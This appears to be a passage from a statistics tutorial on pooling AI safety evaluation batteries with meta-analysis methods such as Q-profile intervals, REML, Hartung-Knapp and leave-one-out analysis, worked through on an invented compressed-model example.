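The test-based intervals of Thorlund and colleagues usually included the final I-squared. They missed it at some point in three of the 16 meta-analyses, always with five to eight trials. In one of these, five trials of a technique for reusing patients' own blood gave an interval from 0% to 69%, but the final value was 77%. The final value is itself an estimate and includes the early trials, so this is a fairly lenient test of the method.

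The Q-profile method gives an interval for tau. For each candidate value, the analyst recalculates Q with weights of 1/(SE² + tau²), as in the Paule-Mandel method. If the candidate is correct, the new Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose Q falls between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution.

For five batteries, those percentiles are 0.48 and 11.14. In the example, Q is 11.57 when tau is zero, just above that range. It falls to 11.14 when tau is 0.23 pp and to 0.48 when tau is 6.2 pp, so the interval for tau is 0.2 to 6.2 pp. That interval extends from batteries that practically agree to a spread where about a third of batteries would have true effects more than 6 pp from the mean.

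The lower limit of the test-based interval for I-squared is reasonable here, but the upper limit of 87% is probably too low. A tau of 6.2 pp corresponds to an I-squared of about 98%, well above that limit. If all five standard errors were equal, the exact distribution of Q would give an interval for I-squared of 4% to 96%.

*Methods to estimate the between-study variance and its uncertainty in meta-analysis* (Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues, 2015) recommends the Q-profile method, which gives exact confidence intervals if the random-effects model holds and the standard errors are known. But *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q-statistic* (Van Aert, Van Assen and Viechtbauer, 2019) found that intervals of this type can miss the true value too often when those assumptions fail, especially with small studies. The same problem arises with a battery in which only a few items changed.

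The Q-profile interval can also be empty, because Q may be below the 2.5th percentile even with tau at zero. This happens by chance 2.5% of the time when the true effects are equal. We would expect it more often if the batteries shared errors from one judge, so an empty interval is a reason to check for shared errors before trusting the agreement.

Bhandari and Wade's steering study estimated a tau of zero for its 8-bit pool of three models. But if we treat the three standard errors as equal, the published intervals imply that the true tau could be as high as about 9 pp, three times the study's equivalence margin.

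### Choosing an estimator of tau

The DerSimonian-Laird and Paule-Mandel methods gave different values of tau for the five batteries. A third method, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), estimates tau as the value that makes the observed disagreement most probable, taking into account that the average is also an estimate.

| Method | Tau in the five-battery example | Corresponding I-squared |
|---|---|---|
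| DerSimonian-Laird | 1.33 pp | 65% |
| REML | 1.50 pp | 71% |
| Paule-Mandel | 1.74 pp | 77% |

The methods differ only in how they weight the batteries, so they would agree if all the standard errors were equal. When the standard errors differ, the choice of method can change the apparent conclusion. In an example on the website of metafor, an R package for meta-analysis, seven estimators applied to the same dataset gave I-squared values from 0% to 43%.

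Simulation studies disagree about which estimator is best. Veroniki and colleagues reviewed the literature and favoured Paule-Mandel for both yes-or-no and continuous outcomes, but also considered REML a good choice for continuous ones. Langan, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of heterogeneity variance estimators in simulated random-effects meta-analyses*, note that eight of 12 earlier simulation studies recommended a method their own authors had invented, and that three studies favouring Paule-Mandel had not simulated large differences in study size.

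Langan and colleagues, who proposed no method of their own, compared nine estimators of tau² on simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 100 studies, with 5,000 meta-analyses for each combination of settings. DerSimonian-Laird tended to underestimate tau² when studies were small or events were rare. Paule-Mandel overestimated it considerably when half the studies had 40 participants and the other half had thousands, probably because it gives small studies a relatively large weight. Langan and colleagues recommend REML as the best compromise.

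That is a reasonable default for safety batteries, although the simulations used odds ratios and standardised mean differences instead of paired differences in percentage points. Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2019), in *Estimation in meta-analyses of mean difference and standardized mean difference*, found that performance varies widely between effect measures. REML is also iterative and occasionally fails to converge, which is more likely with few studies.

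Choosing a different estimator does not make up for having few batteries. Langan and colleagues found that every method was imprecise with fewer than ten studies and often failed to detect high heterogeneity. They advise always reporting an interval. In the example, the three estimates differ by at most 0.4 pp, but the Q-profile interval is 6 pp wide.

Low bias does not make an estimate reliable either. With four equally precise batteries and a tau equal to their standard error, the estimated tau² is only 14% too high on average, but it is zero in almost a third of analyses. Nor does a single bad estimate show bias. In *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity*, Hemming, Hughes and colleagues (2020) simulated ten trials with a tau² of 0.2, estimated it at 0.14, and suggested that the gap reflected downward bias. With ten trials, random error alone could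 easily produce a gap that large.

### Choosing a model because Q is not significant

Many analysts test Q first and use the common-effect model if the result is not significant. Yang and colleagues still describe such a test as a possible guide to choosing the model. With few batteries, analysts who follow this rule will usually end up with the common-effect model because the test has too little power to reject it.

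With equal standard errors and normally distributed effects, the average effect across batteries is statistically independent of the spread between them. A low Q therefore doesn't make the average a more accurate estimate of the mean true effect. The average has a variance of (SE² + tau²)/k whether or not the test is significant, but the common-effect interval is based on only SE²/k.

| True I² (four batteries) | Chance that the rule selects the common-effect model | Chance that its 95% interval then contains the mean true effect |
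|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 73% | 83% |
| 80% | 33% | 62% |

When the true I-squared is 50%, the rule selects the common-effect model in 73% of analyses, and in those analyses the interval misses the mean true effect 17% of the time instead of 5%. Testing at the 10% level reduces the 73% to 63%, but when the common-effect model is selected, its interval misses at least as often.

It makes more sense to choose the model according to whether the batteries are the whole set of interest or a sample from a wider class, whatever the value of Q. The common-effect model is simpler and gives a narrower interval when the true effects are equal, but the evaluator can't tell from a non-significant Q whether they are equal.

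Dropping the test solves only part of the problem. When the true I-squared is 50%, 32% of four-battery analyses estimate tau as zero, and the usual random-effects calculation then gives the same result as the common-effect one. In another 41%, the estimate is positive but Q is not significant, so relying on the test would discard evidence of heterogeneity that the random-effects model uses.

### Putting a prior on tau

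A Bayesian analysis can avoid treating tau as exactly zero. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses a prior, a probability distribution for tau. The analyst then multiplies the prior probability of each value of tau by the likelihood of the observed effects under that value, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is the posterior distribution.

A weakly informative prior allows all plausible values but gives little probability to absurd ones. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) discuss such priors in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. About 95% of its probability lies below twice its scale, so a scale of 5 pp allows tau to be as high as 10 pp but makes 20 pp almost impossible.

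Applying three half-normal priors to the five-battery example, with a flat prior on the mean effect, gives these results:

| Scale of the prior | Chance that tau exceeds 1 pp, before the data | Chance that tau exceeds 1 pp, after the data | Median tau after the data | 95% interval for tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 32% | 45% | 0.9 pp | 0.1 to 2.2 pp |
| 2 pp | 62% | 69% | 1.4 pp | 0.1 to 3.5 pp |
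| 5 pp | 84% | 79% | 1.8 pp | 0.2 to 5.5 pp |

All three intervals are narrower than the Q-profile interval, but the extra precision comes from the prior. Even though Q was significant, the data changed the probability that tau exceeds 1 pp by no more than 13 percentage points. With the 1 pp prior, the upper limit of 2.2 pp equals the prior's 97.5th percentile. An evaluator who wanted to claim that the batteries broadly agreed could get most of the support for that claim by choosing that prior.

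Veroniki and colleagues describe a simulation comparing 13 priors, in which results could vary substantially when there were few studies. Inverse-gamma priors performed poorly in small meta-analyses. Analysts often use them because they seem uninformative, but they can strongly affect the estimate of tau.

Medical researchers can base a prior on the heterogeneity in earlier meta-analyses, as *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) describes. Safety evaluators don't seem to have a comparable archive of effects across batteries, but they can still justify a prior using what they know about the change being tested. For example, if mild compression has rarely moved any unsafe rate by more than 4 pp in earlier tests, a prior scale of 2 pp is easier to defend than 5 pp.

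The evaluator should choose the main prior before seeing the results, then repeat the analysis with a scale about half as large and one at least twice as large. Putting the prior and posterior probabilities side by side, as in the table above, lets readers see how much the data contributed. If the conclusion changes between these scales, the report should give the scale at which it changes.

### Few small batteries and few very large ones

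Four batteries are too few to estimate tau well, however long they are, but their length strongly affects what heterogeneity Q can detect. Suppose an evaluator has a decision margin of 2 percentage points and would worry about a tau above 1 percentage point. As before, 7% of each battery's items change.

| | Four small batteries | Four very large batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Items per battery | 170 | 11,000 |
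| Standard error | 2.0 pp | 0.25 pp |
| True tau | 1.5 pp | 0.5 pp |
| True I-squared | 36% | 80% |
| Chance that Q is significant at 5% | 17% | 67% |
| Chance that I-squared is reported as 0% | 41% | 10% |

The small batteries have three times the heterogeneity of the very large ones, enough to matter for the decision, but Q is a quarter as likely to detect it. An evaluator who relied on Q would usually pool the small batteries without a warning and hesitate to pool the very large ones, where the differences are minor.

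Someone starting with the four small batteries could quadruple the number of items in each or run 16 small batteries instead. Either option takes about 2,700 items in total. If tau is 1.5 pp, the chance of a significant Q is 49% with the four longer batteries and 38% with the 16 short ones. But the 16 short batteries estimate tau much more precisely. When Q equals its expected value, the Q-profile interval for tau is 0 to 3.3 pp with the 16 short batteries and 0.2 to 6.6 pp with the four longer ones. If 16 batteries of the same kind exist, running them is the better way to put an upper bound on tau.

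## Choosing the pooled estimate, its interval and the verdict

The five invented batteries have three defensible averages: 1.42 pp with inverse-variance weights, 1.85 pp under the random-effects model and 2.20 pp with equal weights. Running more batteries would improve the estimate of tau but would not settle which average to report, because the three averages estimate different quantities.

Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018) show in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis* that, with large studies, the inverse-variance average and its standard error are statistically sound whether or not the true effects are equal. Heterogeneity only changes which quantity the average estimates. They reject the advice in many textbooks to check that the effects are homogeneous before using inverse-variance weights.

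### Matching the average to the question

| Question | Average | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| What effect do all the batteries share? | Common effect, 1.42 pp | The true effects are equal |
| What is the mean effect across the wider class of batteries? | Random effects, 1.85 pp | The five are like random draws from that class |
| What is the average effect on exactly these five? | Stated weights, 2.20 pp if equal | Nothing about how the effects are related |

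The common-effect average also suits the simpler question of whether compression changed anything at all. If all the true effects were zero, they would be equal, so the common-effect calculation is correct under that hypothesis even if the real effects differ. The average is 3.4 standard errors from zero (p = 0.0007), which is strong evidence that compression did some damage on at least one battery.

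Rice and colleagues give a formula that splits the evidence against "no change anywhere" into two parts. If we divide each battery's effect by its standard error, square the results and add them up, we get 23.10 for the five batteries. The same calculation for the common-effect average gives 11.53, and the remainder, 11.57, is Q. About half of the evidence therefore comes from a general shift towards unsafe responses, and half from disagreement between batteries.

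Estimating the size of the damage is harder. Rice and colleagues think a common effect is plausible only when studies are nearly replicates, and batteries on jailbreaks and social bias are not. The random-effects average is higher because it weights the batteries more equally, raising the jailbreak battery's share from 8% to 14% and lowering the bias battery's from 36% to 25%.

The mean that this average estimates is useful if the batteries are a sample from a wider class that the evaluator cares about. Some analysts give a weaker justification for the model, which is that they had no reason in advance to expect a larger effect on one battery than on another. Rice and colleagues point out that this argument alone doesn't explain why the mean would be useful. An evaluator who cannot describe the wider class should probably report an average over the batteries in hand.

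### Why item counts should not set the weights

When the true effects differ, the inverse-variance average still describes a population, but an odd one. Rice and colleagues show that each study's weight is proportional to its share of all subjects multiplied by the information per subject. For safety batteries, the subjects are test items. With paired results, the information per item is roughly 1 divided by the share of items that changed. A battery therefore gets more weight if it has many items or if few of them change, though neither is a reason to care more about the harm it measures.

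Suppose the developer of the bias battery releases a version with four times as many items, and the measured effect stays at 0.5 pp. Its standard error halves, so its weight in the common-effect average quadruples. That average falls from 1.42 to 0.94 pp, although compression does the same damage as before. The random-effects average falls only from 1.85 to 1.78 pp, and the equal-weight average stays at 2.20 pp.

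The same problem arose in a well-known case in medicine, where several small trials suggested that intravenous magnesium helps patients after a heart attack, but two large ones, with 58,050 and 6,213 patients, found no benefit. With inverse-variance weights, the large trials determine the average. According to Rice and colleagues, this weighting is reasonable only if the combined patients represent the population of interest, and otherwise the small trials should get more weight.

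Stevens (2026), in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects and fixed effects approaches*, objects that when analysts use inverse-variance weights without assuming a common effect, the variances of the studies they happen to find define the quantity they estimate. The confidence interval does not allow for this. The objection is somewhat weaker for an evaluator, who picks the batteries and knows their lengths in advance. But nobody knows beforehand how many items will change, so the data still partly determine the quantity being estimated.

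Stating the weights in advance avoids the problem. Let a be each battery's chosen share, with the shares adding up to 1. Then

average = sum of (a × effect)

standard error = √(sum of a² × SE²)

With equal weights, the average for these five batteries is 2.20 pp, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 3.15 pp. An evaluator who considers jailbreaks the main danger might give the jailbreak battery 40% of the weight and the others 15% each, which raises the average to 3.15 pp (1.85 to 4.45). These weights are a value judgement, but readers can see and dispute them. Either average is somewhat less precise than one that uses inverse-variance weights.

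Equal weights can also badly distort the pooled estimate, particularly when the effects are ratios. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used activation-steering vectors to push four language models towards or away from risk. They then removed certain components and measured what fraction of the steering effect remained. For one family of vectors, the unweighted averages of this fraction were −0.06 and −0.74, while the precision-weighted averages of the same results were +0.71 and +0.38.

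The negative averages came mostly from three results of −3.88, −8.85 and −12.54. In each, the original steering effect was close to zero, so dividing by it produced a huge number. Precision weighting reduced their influence, but they are not meaningful measurements of a remaining fraction under any weights. When they calculated their main figures, Kocielnik and colleagues sensibly left out results whose original effect was indistinguishable from noise.

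In another part of the study, the remaining effect was 32% with precision weights, 17% as a median and 14% as a ratio of averages. All three supported the same conclusion, because the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from that of a random vector. Safety evaluators can avoid most of this trouble by pooling percentage-point changes instead of relative changes. An increase from 0.2% to 0.6% unsafe responses is only 0.4 percentage points, but it is a 200% relative rise, which could dominate an equal-weight average.

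### The Hartung-Knapp interval

The usual 95% interval for the random-effects average extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. In the example, the standard error is 0.75 pp, so the interval is 0.38 to 3.32 pp. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* explains that this calculation ignores the uncertainty in the estimate of tau.

Hartung and Knapp, and independently Sidik and Jonkman, proposed two corrections. The first rescales the standard error according to how widely the effects are actually spread:

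q = sum of [weight × (effect − average)²] / (k − 1)

The analyst computes q using the random-effects weights, 1/(SE² + tau²), and the random-effects average. If the estimate of tau fits the data, q is about 1. A larger value means the effects are more spread out than they would be under the model. The analyst multiplies the standard error by √q and replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

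For the five batteries, q is 1.36, so the standard error rises from 0.75 to 0.87 pp. The t value for 4 degrees of freedom is 2.78. Their product is 2.43 pp, so the interval around the estimate of 1.85 pp runs from −0.58 to 4.28 pp. Most of the extra width comes from the t value. The choice of estimator for tau matters less, since Paule-Mandel gives −0.57 to 4.46 pp.

If the effects happen to lie very close together, q is near zero and the Hartung-Knapp interval can be narrower than the ordinary one. The modified Hartung-Knapp method prevents this by setting q to 1 whenever it is smaller, so the correction never shrinks the standard error. The modification does not change the interval for the five batteries, because their q is already above 1.

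Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification for random-effects meta-analysis*, tested the original and modified methods on simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 11 studies, with 10,000 for each combination of settings. The original method worked very well when all studies were the same size. When some were ten times larger than others, its intervals missed the true mean too often, especially with few studies. The modified intervals did not have this problem, but they were often wider than necessary. With the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of tau, the modification changed 61% of the intervals on average.

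In a real example from the same paper, three studies of a genetic variant in childhood arthritis gave an estimated tau of zero and a q of 0.31. The ordinary and Hartung-Knapp intervals both excluded zero, but the modified one included it, so the verdict depended on the choice of interval. The zero estimate of tau was weak evidence of agreement, since its Q-profile interval extended to values corresponding to an I-squared of 90%.

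The main objection to the modified method is that its interval is too wide when there are only two or three studies. Suppose two batteries, each with a standard error of 1 pp, give effects of 1.45 and 1.55 pp. The ordinary interval for their average runs from 0.1 to 2.9 pp. The unmodified Hartung-Knapp interval runs from 0.9 to 2.1 pp, which is far too narrow given the standard errors. The modified interval runs from −7.5 to 10.5 pp, which is too wide to be useful.

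We can express this as the number of test items needed. Suppose the measured average and the estimated tau are both zero, 7% of each battery's items change, and the evaluator wants a 95% interval that rules out an increase of 2 pp.

| Batteries | t value (instead of 1.96) | Items per battery, ordinary interval | Items per battery, modified Hartung-Knapp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 340 | 14,100 |
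| 3 | 4.30 | 220 | 1,080 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 170 | 440 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 130 | 270 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 110 | 190 |

Röver and colleagues describe the case of two studies as effectively unsolved, because the analyst must choose between too many false findings and almost no power. With about four or more batteries, the modified method's extra loss of power is tolerable. The method is then a good default for estimating a population mean from safety batteries, because their standard errors usually differ and an interval that is too narrow could lead an evaluator to accept a harmful change.

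The Hartung-Knapp method still has critics. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, conclude that it may be a suitable replacement for the standard approach, but advise analysts to be ready to defend it and to report conventional results as a check. In *Appropriate age range for introduction of complementary feeding into an infant's diet*, a panel used the unmodified method but added sensitivity analyses, noting the criticism that its intervals can become narrower when tau is estimated as zero.

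### Predicting the effect on a new battery

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean effect. A prediction interval gives a range for the true effect on a new battery of the same kind, which users may care about more because it bears on the next kind of prompt they try.

The new battery's true effect differs from the population mean with variance tau². The estimated mean also differs from the population mean, with variance SE². These two deviations are independent, so the variances add:

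prediction interval = average ± t × √(tau² + SE²)

In the example, tau² is 1.76 and SE² is 0.56, which sum to 2.32, and the square root of that is 1.52 pp. The usual formula uses a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom to allow for estimating both the mean and tau. With 3 degrees of freedom, t is 3.18, and the interval runs from −3.0 to 6.7 pp. Some analysts use k − 1 degrees of freedom instead, which gives −2.4 to 6.1 pp.

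The upper end of the interval is more believable than the lower end, which includes substantial improvements in safety even though none of the five batteries showed any. The interval extends that low because the model is based on the assumption that true effects are distributed symmetrically around the mean. The high jailbreak result increases tau, which widens the interval equally in both directions.

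With few batteries, neither version is reliable. The k − 2 formula cannot be used at all with two batteries, and with three its t value is 12.71. For four equally precise batteries, we can calculate how often each version contains the true effect on a fifth:

| True I-squared | Degrees of freedom | All analyses | Analyses that estimate tau as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | k − 2 | 97% | 92% |
| 50% | k − 1 | 93% | 81% |
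| 80% | k − 2 | 95% | 65% |
| 80% | k − 1 | 91% | 51% |

The k − 2 version of the prediction interval is well calibrated only on average across all analyses, because some intervals are much too wide and others much too narrow. The interval is narrowest when tau is estimated as zero, and it can then miss a third or more of new batteries. Evaluators should therefore be most sceptical of a narrow prediction interval when the estimate of tau is zero.

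### Applying the decision margin

Suppose the developer of the compressed model decided before testing to accept the copy only if the upper end of the 95% interval was below 2 pp. If the true average increase were exactly 2 pp, the copy would pass only 2.5% of the time with a correctly calibrated interval.

| Estimate | Average (pp) | 95% interval (pp) | Excludes zero? | Upper end below 2 pp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
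| Common effect | 1.42 | 0.60 to 2.24 | Yes | No |
| Random effects, ordinary interval | 1.85 | 0.38 to 3.32 | Yes | No |
| Random effects, Hartung-Knapp | 1.85 | −0.58 to 4.28 | No | No |
| Equal weights, these five batteries | 2.20 | 1.25 to 3.15 | Yes | No |
| New battery, k − 2 prediction interval | 1.85 | −3.0 to 6.7 | No | No |

The copy fails under every estimate. It would still fail with the 90% intervals some equivalence tests use, because even the most favourable of them, the common-effect interval, would reach 2.10 pp. But every interval's lower end is below 2 pp, so we cannot conclude under any estimate that the average damage exceeds the margin. The correct verdict is that the developer has not shown the copy to be acceptable.

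The Hartung-Knapp row shows why "no significant change" is a poor reason to approve a model. Its interval includes zero, so a developer could truthfully report that compression caused no statistically significant increase in unsafe responses. But the interval also includes an increase of 4 pp, twice the margin. Conversely, an interval from 0.3 to 1.1 pp would show a statistically significant increase, but all of it would be below the 2 pp margin the developer had already agreed to accept.

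These two standards create opposite incentives. If a model passes whenever the harm is not statistically significant, a developer can improve its chances by running short tests with wide intervals. If the harm must be shown to be within the margin, the developer has to collect enough data. Similarly, a wide Hartung-Knapp interval makes the margin rule harder to pass but the significance rule easier.

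Longer batteries may not be enough, however. With about twice as many items and the same measured effects, the common-effect interval would fall just below 2 pp. But if the true tau is 1.33 pp, the mean effect across a wider class of batteries would still have a standard error of 0.59 pp even if the batteries were infinitely long, because there would be only five batteries. With a t value of 2.78, the copy could then pass only if its average effect were below about 0.35 pp.

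### Adding a limit for each battery

A pass on the average can hide a serious failure on one battery. If the other four effects had been slightly negative, the copy could have passed even though its unsafe responses to jailbreaks rose by 6 pp. When one harm alone could be severe enough to stop a release, the evaluator should set a limit for each battery as well as a margin for the average.

A strict version of the limit requires every battery's 95% interval to end below it. With a limit of 5 pp, the jailbreak battery fails because its interval reaches 8.9 pp, while the other four pass. Testing more batteries does not make this rule more lenient, because a copy whose true effect on any battery reaches the limit must still pass on that battery, and it has at most a 2.5% chance of doing so.

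The drawback is that harmless changes fail more often. Even if compression had no effect, random error would make the copy fail about 10% of the time with a 5 pp limit and about 70% of the time with a 3 pp limit, given the example's standard errors. Strict limits are practical only when each battery is long enough that a harmless change would usually pass.

A more lenient rule rejects the copy only if a battery's whole interval lies above the limit. The jailbreak interval starts at 3.1 pp, so the copy would narrowly fail with a limit of 3 pp. An undamaged copy would almost never fail this test, but a copy with a true jailbreak effect of 6 pp would pass nearly half the time. The lenient rule is useful alongside the margin on the average, but it is weak protection on its own.

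### Partial pooling as an alternative

Partial pooling is a compromise between one average and a separate result for each battery. It moves each battery's estimate towards the random-effects average:

adjusted effect = B × average + (1 − B) × measured effect, where B = SE²/(SE² + tau²)

Estimates from batteries with large standard errors move the most. In the example, the bias effect rises from 0.5 to 0.8 pp, and the jailbreak effect falls from 6.0 to 3.7 pp. If we treat tau as known, the jailbreak interval changes from 3.1–8.9 pp to about 1.6–5.8 pp.

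That adjustment is sensible if the jailbreak result is probably high by chance, but harmful if jailbreaks really are different. *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* examined the most outlying study and the smallest one separately because estimates from small studies move furthest towards the average. The jailbreak battery is both the outlier and the least precise of the five. An evaluator should therefore check the unadjusted results against per-battery limits, unless they had good reason in advance to expect similar effects across batteries.

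*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows what partial pooling can offer. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The safety concern is that the language models might increase participants' success.

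| Task | Success with AI ÷ success without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Of the participants, 4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without it succeeded, so the ratio of success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

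Inverse-variance weights would be a poor way to combine these tasks, because they put 64% of the weight on pipetting, which is a preliminary skill. Applied to the logarithms of the published ratios, they give an average of 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27), while equal weights give 1.22 (0.91 to 1.64). Both intervals are rough, because the same people attempted all five tasks and the errors are probably correlated.

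Hong and colleagues instead fitted a Bayesian model to each participant's successes and failures. The model allowed participants to differ in skill and the effect of AI to vary between tasks, and it used data from all five tasks to estimate the effect on each. The estimated ratio was 1.32 for the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a hypothetical new task of the same kind (0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI helps on such a task was 85.5%.

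The estimate for a new task is the Bayesian counterpart of a prediction interval. It suggests that success is unlikely to triple but could double, so AI assistance would fail a rule that required the upper end of the interval to be below 2. The estimate also depends on the new task resembling the original five. Five tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies, so the prior distributions probably influenced the width of the interval.

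The evidence for partial pooling was weak. Hong and colleagues compared four models by how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Allowing for differences between participants improved the score from −362.7 to −309.0, but partial pooling across tasks improved it by only 1.8 compared with estimating each task separately. They chose to pool after the trial, because so few participants had completed the tasks, and they label the analysis as post hoc. The pooled estimates were similar under all four models, but the estimates for individual tasks differed.

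### When to report no average

Sometimes the best summary is a table of the separate effects. With two batteries, an evaluator who wants to generalise to others gains little from an average, because the modified Hartung-Knapp interval is too wide to be useful and the ordinary one can be far too narrow. The evaluator can still average over those two batteries alone, but the two results are easy enough to read separately.

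An average is also unhelpful if reasonable weights lead to different verdicts. Suppose the copy passes the margin under equal weights but fails when jailbreaks count for 40% of the average. The verdict then depends on how much jailbreaks matter, which the people responsible for the release have to decide. The evaluator can report the separate effects and the jailbreak weight at which the verdict changes.

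For the invented compressed model, every average leads to the same verdict, so reporting an average does no harm. But a developer who wants to repair the model needs to know that the largest increase was on the jailbreak battery, so the report should give the jailbreak result before any average.

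## Leaving out one battery at a time

The compressed model failed the 2 pp margin under every average, but all of those averages included the jailbreak battery. A leave-one-battery-out analysis tests whether a verdict depends on any single battery. The analyst repeats the pooled analysis k times, each time without one battery:

1. Remove one battery.
2. Re-estimate tau from the remaining batteries, then recalculate the weights, the average and the interval.
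3. Apply the same verdict rule, which here requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 2 pp.
4. Restore the battery and repeat with the next one.

One outlying battery can account for most of tau, so the analyst needs to re-estimate tau after each removal, a step that is easy to skip. With the jailbreak battery removed, the interval reaches 1.88 pp if tau is re-estimated, but 2.76 pp if the analyst keeps the old tau of 1.33 pp. Anything else calculated from the full set needs recalculating too. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a medical case study with four removable data sources, recomputed its baseline values for each reduced dataset to avoid creating artificial shifts.

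These are the results for the five invented batteries, using the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of tau and ordinary intervals:

| Battery left out | Average (pp) | 95% interval (pp) | Tau (pp) | I-squared | Upper end below 2 pp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 0.38 to 3.32 | 1.33 | 65% | No |
| Harmful requests | 2.21 | 0.22 to 4.21 | 1.72 | 73% | No |
| Jailbreaks | 1.03 | 0.18 to 1.88 | 0 | 0% | Yes |
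| Bias | 2.34 | 0.50 to 4.18 | 1.51 | 66% | No |
| Truthfulness | 2.03 | 0.13 to 3.93 | 1.63 | 74% | No |
| Sycophancy | 1.88 | 0.09 to 3.68 | 1.54 | 73% | No |

Every interval excludes zero, so the evidence that compression did some damage does not depend on any one battery. But leaving out the jailbreak battery changes the verdict on the margin, and the copy becomes acceptable.

Removing any other battery raises the average, even sycophancy, whose effect of 2.0 pp is above the original average of 1.85 pp. Without sycophancy, tau rises, the weights become more equal, and the jailbreak battery's share grows from 14% to 18%.

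The verdict without jailbreaks also depends on the method:

| Method | Upper end, all five batteries (pp) | Upper end without jailbreaks (pp) | Verdict changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, ordinary interval | 3.32 | 1.88 | Yes |
| Random effects, unmodified Hartung-Knapp | 4.28 | 1.99 | Yes |
| Random effects, modified Hartung-Knapp | 4.28 | 2.42 | No |
| Equal weights, these batteries only | 3.15 | 2.18 | No |

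Removing the jailbreak battery cuts the average by almost half, but under the modified Hartung-Knapp method the verdict stays the same, only because four batteries give a wide interval. An evaluator who chose that method in advance could truthfully report that no single removal changes the verdict, but that summary would be misleading. A report should therefore include the average and interval from each removal as well as the verdict.

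### Measuring each battery's influence

The deleted residual measures how far a battery's effect lies from what the other batteries would predict:

deleted residual = (effect − average of the others) / √(SE² + tau² + SE² of that average)

The first SE is the battery's own standard error, while tau and the average come from the other batteries. For jailbreaks, the numerator is 6.0 − 1.03, or 4.97 pp. The denominator is √(2.25 + 0 + 0.19), or 1.56 pp, so the deleted residual is 3.2. If we had included the jailbreak battery when estimating the average and tau, it would have been only about 2.1 standard deviations from the average, because an outlier pulls the average towards itself and increases tau.

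A deleted residual beyond about 2 in either direction deserves attention, but with five batteries, one may exceed it by chance. The chance that at least one of five would reach 3.2 is about 0.7% if tau is zero, as estimated. That estimate comes from only four batteries, and its Q-profile interval extends to 2.2 pp. If the true tau were 1 pp, the deleted residual for jailbreaks would fall from 3.2 to 2.5.

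A Baujat plot shows each battery as a point. The horizontal position measures disagreement, as the battery's contribution to Cochran's Q. The vertical position measures the battery's influence on the common-effect average. It is the squared change in that average when the analyst removes the battery, divided by the variance of the average without it.

| Battery | Deleted residual | Contribution to Q | Common-effect average without it (pp) | Influence on the average |
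|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.6 | 0.27 | 1.57 | 0.10 |
| Jailbreaks | 3.2 | 9.33 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Bias | −1.0 | 1.72 | 1.92 | 0.95 |
| Truthfulness | −0.2 | 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.03 |

The jailbreak battery would be far to the right of the plot, but the bias battery would be slightly higher. The bias battery has 36% of the common-effect weight, so removing it raises that average by 0.51 pp, while removing the jailbreak battery moves it by 0.38 pp. An analyst who looked only for outliers would miss the bias battery's influence.

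An all-subsets plot extends the analysis to every combination of two or more batteries. The analyst pools each subset and plots its average against its I-squared. Five batteries give 26 subsets and six give 57, which a computer can pool in well under a second.

In the example, the subsets form two separate groups. The 15 that include jailbreaks have averages from 1.9 to 3.9 pp and I-squared values from 65% to 91%. The 11 without jailbreaks have averages from 0.7 to 1.7 pp and I-squared values from 0% to 14%. If the disagreement were spread evenly across the batteries, we would expect the subsets to form one continuous group.

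Five of the 26 subsets pass the margin with ordinary intervals. All five leave out jailbreaks and include bias, the battery with the smallest effect.

### Checking an outlying battery before removing it

The leave-one-out result does not justify dropping the jailbreak battery. A deleted residual of 3.2 is evidence that this battery's effect differs from the others, but not that its result is wrong. Compression may have weakened the model's resistance to manipulation while doing little other damage. In that case, the outlying result reflects the harm that the evaluation was meant to find, and dropping the battery would lead evaluators to approve the model despite that harm.

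The same applies to statistical models that automatically give outliers less weight. They can protect an average from a faulty measurement, but they cannot distinguish one from a real failure.

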